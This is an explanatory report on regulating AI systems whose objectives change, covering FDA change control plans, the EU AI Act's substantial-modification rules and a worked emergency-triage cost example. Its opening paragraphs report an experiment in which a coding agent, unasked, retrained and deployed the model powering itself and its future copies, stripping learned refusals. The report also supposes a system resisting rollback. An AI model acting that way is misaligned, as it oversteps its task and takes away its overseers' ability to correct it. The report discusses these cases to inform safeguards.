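An AI system may be able to change itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent, given a routine maintenance task, retrained the model that powered both the application and future copies of itself, then put the new version into use. Nobody had told it to train or replace a model. The experiments also showed that training started by an agent can remove learned refusals. A list of authorised staff would not have prevented the retraining, so developers also need to control which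 programs can access the parameters, the training tools and the release process.

Each added change doubles the number of combinations to test, so five changes produce 32. OpenAI's review of GPT-4o showed the risk of relying on separate tests. A plan that needs only six tests is to test all five changes together, then repeat the test five times, leaving out a different change each time. These tests would show whether the full update is safe and often which change caused a fault. They could miss the cause if two changes each produce the same fault, because removing either one would leave the other.

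The order of changes can also matter. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, scores a series of updates against the version already on the road and counts the cases that get worse. It also repeats the training with different random starting values so evaluators can distinguish the effects of order from chance.

Developers can most easily test whether they can restore an earlier version of a system before they need to do it. They can delete a harmful document from an assistant's memory, but the Oxford initiative points out that nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern reliably from a model's parameters. They therefore have to restore an earlier copy of the model, which also loses everything useful it has learned since. If the assistant keeps its memory files, the old behaviour may not return, because saved strategies alone were enough to halve refusals in Shao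 and colleagues' experiment. Developers should also be able to restore the old version without the system's cooperation, in case its current objective gives it a reason to prevent this.

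## US medical devices and the EU AI Act: rules for systems that change

Developers can usually choose which tests to repeat after they change a system's objective, but in some fields the law requires some of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell many medical devices, including software. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems in uses that it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and emergency care. Both the FDA's rules and the Act define which changes to an already assessed version need a new assessment. Neither has a rule specifically about changes of objective, so whether such a change needs one depends on how the company has described its product and on what the change does.

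### The US change control plan

A manufacturer can get FDA authorisation in three main ways. The riskiest devices need full approval. Many others need only clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of lower-risk device. After release, the manufacturer must generally make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that alters the intended use. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* points out that regulators developed such rules for devices that changed slowly. The rules cause only minor problems for a model that is retrained occasionally, but major ones for a model that learns in near real time.

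In December 2022 Congress added section 515C (U.S. Code section 360e–4) to the main US law on medical devices. It lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another submission. The device must already be safe and effective without those changes. Other companies can use only the original version as a predicate, the existing device to which a new one is compared for clearance, unless FDA later clears a changed version separately. This limits gradual drift from one device to the next.

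FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued the guidance in August 2025, with the same three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, with a reason for each. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same at every hospital.
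2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance. If a change fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

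The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. Together with the impact assessment, this guards against slow decline over many updates and against harmful combinations of changes like the one in the GPT-4o update.

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be breaking the law, and FDA can seek a court order or seize the product. FDA says every planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The words "intended use" don't appear in section 515C, but for cleared devices the limit follows from the requirement of substantial equivalence, since a device with a different intended use is not equivalent to its predicate. FDA generally expects changes to stay within the indications for use as well, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for.

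Few manufacturers have adopted these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of those 43 devices had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts above and a plan for notifying users. The ordinary rule about significant changes still applies to most devices.

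FDA is also working on wider rules. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency intends to finalise in the 2027 fiscal year its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole lifecycle. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

### A quieter alarm and a new claim

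In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Its authorised plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the retrained model still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original.

FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points. The manufacturer tests both versions on the same 2,000 emergencies. The original detects 1,800 and the new version 1,790, or 89.5%. The new version misses 60 that the original caught and catches 50 that the original missed. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1.5 to +0.5 percentage points. A loss of 1.5 points is still within the limit, so if false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer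 can release the update without a new submission.

With only 400 emergencies and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −2.8 to +1.8 points. The change would fail because the manufacturer could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Whether a change passes therefore depends on the size of the test set as well as the pass mark.

Reducing a device's false alarms changes the content of its objective if engineers do it by raising the penalty for false alarms in training. The FDA lists loss functions, the formulas that score a model's errors in training, among the parts a manufacturer might plan to modify. An authorised plan can therefore cover a new objective, as long as it describes the change and the test results pass.

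In FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it starts. Detection and false alarms are unchanged. The manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability, but needs a new submission because the plan covered only detection and contained no method for testing predictions. A manufacturer also needs a new submission if it makes a listed change in a way the plan doesn't allow. In another FDA example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard to decide which answers are correct.

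### Intended purpose and substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. Some assessments involve an outside body, and the provider carries out the others itself.

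The assessment refers to the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose is therefore largely what the provider has written down, and it may differ from the objective the system optimises and from any goal it has learned.

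A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The wording leaves unclear whether a provider can avoid a new assessment by planning a change of purpose in advance. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests that the provider cannot, because it treats a system with a changed purpose as a new system.

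The recital also covers systems that keep learning after release and automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. The resulting changes are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and the initial assessment covered them. The US plan is similar, but it is a separate document that FDA authorises, whereas an EU provider that assesses its own system also judges its own plan.

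How broadly providers define the first assessment can therefore affect how often they need a new one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a tool that ranks job applicants. The employer's HR department uses settings supplied by the vendor to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The tool's risks may change even though its code and training data stay the same. CERRE presents this as a borderline case, along with routine retraining that slightly changes results for different groups of applicants.

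A change to one system can also affect others that nobody has modified. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's risk score for surgical patients feeds into a separate ward alarm, which uses tighter limits for high-risk patients. The provider recalibrates the score on newer data under a change plan, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But if some patients move from the high-risk to the low-risk group, the alarm may warn staff about them later. Each system could still comply with its own assessment while the two together became less safe.

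### When someone else changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the Act, another company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or if it changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. The new provider must then meet the Act's requirements. The original provider must generally cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

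For example, a company might license a general-purpose chat system and build a tool with it that filters job applications. CERRE says the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose, even though it has not altered the underlying model. The outcome is less clear if the company gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in HR use it to compare candidates. An agent might also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to this case, because the system's purpose in practice would come from its own behaviour rather than from anyone's decision about how to use it.

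A separate test applies to companies that modify general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rough measure, this applies when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

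If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. A modifier that becomes a new provider has duties only for the modification.

Computing power is a poor measure of how far a model's behaviour has changed. The insecure-code training that misaligned GPT-4o, for example, must have taken far less than a third of the original computation. A company could use much more computation to teach a model another language without changing how it treats users. The measure is easy to apply and spares small companies most of the duties, but it would miss many of the changes of objective that matter most. If a company put a model with one of these changes to a high-risk use, it could still be responsible for the resulting system under Article 25.

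### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in a law that the Official Journal of the European Union published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These are the main dates for systems that change:

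| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment comes into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

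According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where other product laws give enough protection to replace some of the Act's requirements. Makers of medical devices therefore don't yet know exactly which of the Act's requirements a later change could affect. The EU's medical device rules already require outside approval for some changes to certified devices. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification.

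### A triage tool with a cost term

Suppose an emergency department uses a tool to rank waiting patients. Its stated purpose is to help staff decide whom to see next. It adds up a list of weighted terms for each patient and puts the patient with the highest total first. At first the list has only one term, the expected health benefit h of being seen next. The manufacturer then adds the cost of treatment k, in hundreds of dollars, with a weight of −w:

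priority = h − wk.

The objective is still a weighted sum, and the same code adds up the terms and sorts the patients. One patient has an expected benefit of 10 and would cost $800 to treat, while another has an expected benefit of 7 and would cost $200.

| Weight on cost, w | First patient | Second patient | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | First |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 | First |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | tie |
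| 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 | Second |

The cost term may be justified, since the hospital could use the savings to treat other people. But at a weight of 0.6, a patient who would benefit more has to wait longer because their treatment is expensive.

**In the United States**, the rule on significant changes is the most likely to apply. Whether it applies depends on how the change could affect patients, even though the purpose and code are the same. If the cost term could delay care for seriously ill patients, the manufacturer needs a new submission, unless an authorised plan covers the change.

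FDA would have good reason to refuse such a plan. It describes suitable changes as "including" those meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, which leaves some room for other kinds, but this change is meant to save money. A vaguely worded plan is a more realistic danger. Suppose FDA has authorised the manufacturer to "re-optimise the ranking" as long as the share of critically ill patients placed in the top group falls by no more than 2 points. The share was 95% for every kind of patient. With the cost term, it stays at 95% for nine tenths of critically ill patients but falls to 85% for the tenth who are most expensive to treat. The overall share is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 85 = 94%, a drop of 1 point, so the change passes.

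FDA recommends that planned changes be specific and that manufacturers check high-risk groups separately, which should prevent this. However, manufacturers usually group patients by age, sex or disease, and might not think to group them by cost. Without a plan, the manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a change is significant. If it looked only at the overall figure and decided that the change was not significant, it would record the decision in its own files, and FDA might not learn of it before patients were affected.

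The limit on intended use probably would not apply, because the tool still helps staff decide whom to see next. The label could matter more. If it describes the tool as ranking patients by medical urgency, adding cost to the ranking makes the label misleading, and US law treats a device with a misleading label as misbranded.

**In the EU**, Annex III lists emergency patient triage by name, so the tool is high-risk whether or not it is also a medical device. Whether its intended purpose has changed depends on the provider's documents. Adding cost to the ranking probably changes the purpose if the provider promised to rank patients "by clinical urgency", but probably doesn't if it promised only to "support patient prioritisation". The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, so a provider that used the broader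 wording could more easily claim that the tool performs as well as before.

The compliance test is more likely to apply. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to state what a system is designed to optimise for, so the provider must at least update it. The provider must also reconsider the risks, since the original assessment did not cover delays for patients who are expensive to treat. Whether the cost term is a substantial modification depends on what "affected" means. If it means that the provider has to demonstrate compliance again, the cost term qualifies. If it means that the system no longer complies, a provider could update its documents, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and avoid a new assessment. The recital refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, which supports the first reading, but a recital can't override the Act's articles.

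The exemption for systems that keep learning would not cover the new term, because an engineer added it by hand. The provider could instead have planned for the term in the initial assessment, for example by testing weights from 0 to 0.4. It would have had to test those weights on many patients, since other pairs of patients would change places at different weights.

If the hospital adds the cost term itself, it may become the responsible party. Under the AI Act, a hospital that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and has to arrange the new assessment. Staff who had only changed a setting might not expect this, and CERRE's recruitment example shows how unsure they would be whether the rule applied. FDA's guidance on change control plans is written for manufacturers and doesn't settle what happens when a customer changes a weight through a menu the manufacturer supplied.

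Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system already in use when the new duties begin generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If the manufacturer adds the cost term in November 2027, the tool may stay outside the high-risk rules until its next significant change. The same edit in January 2028 could bring the whole tool under them if a new weight counts as a significant change in design, a phrase the Act does not define.
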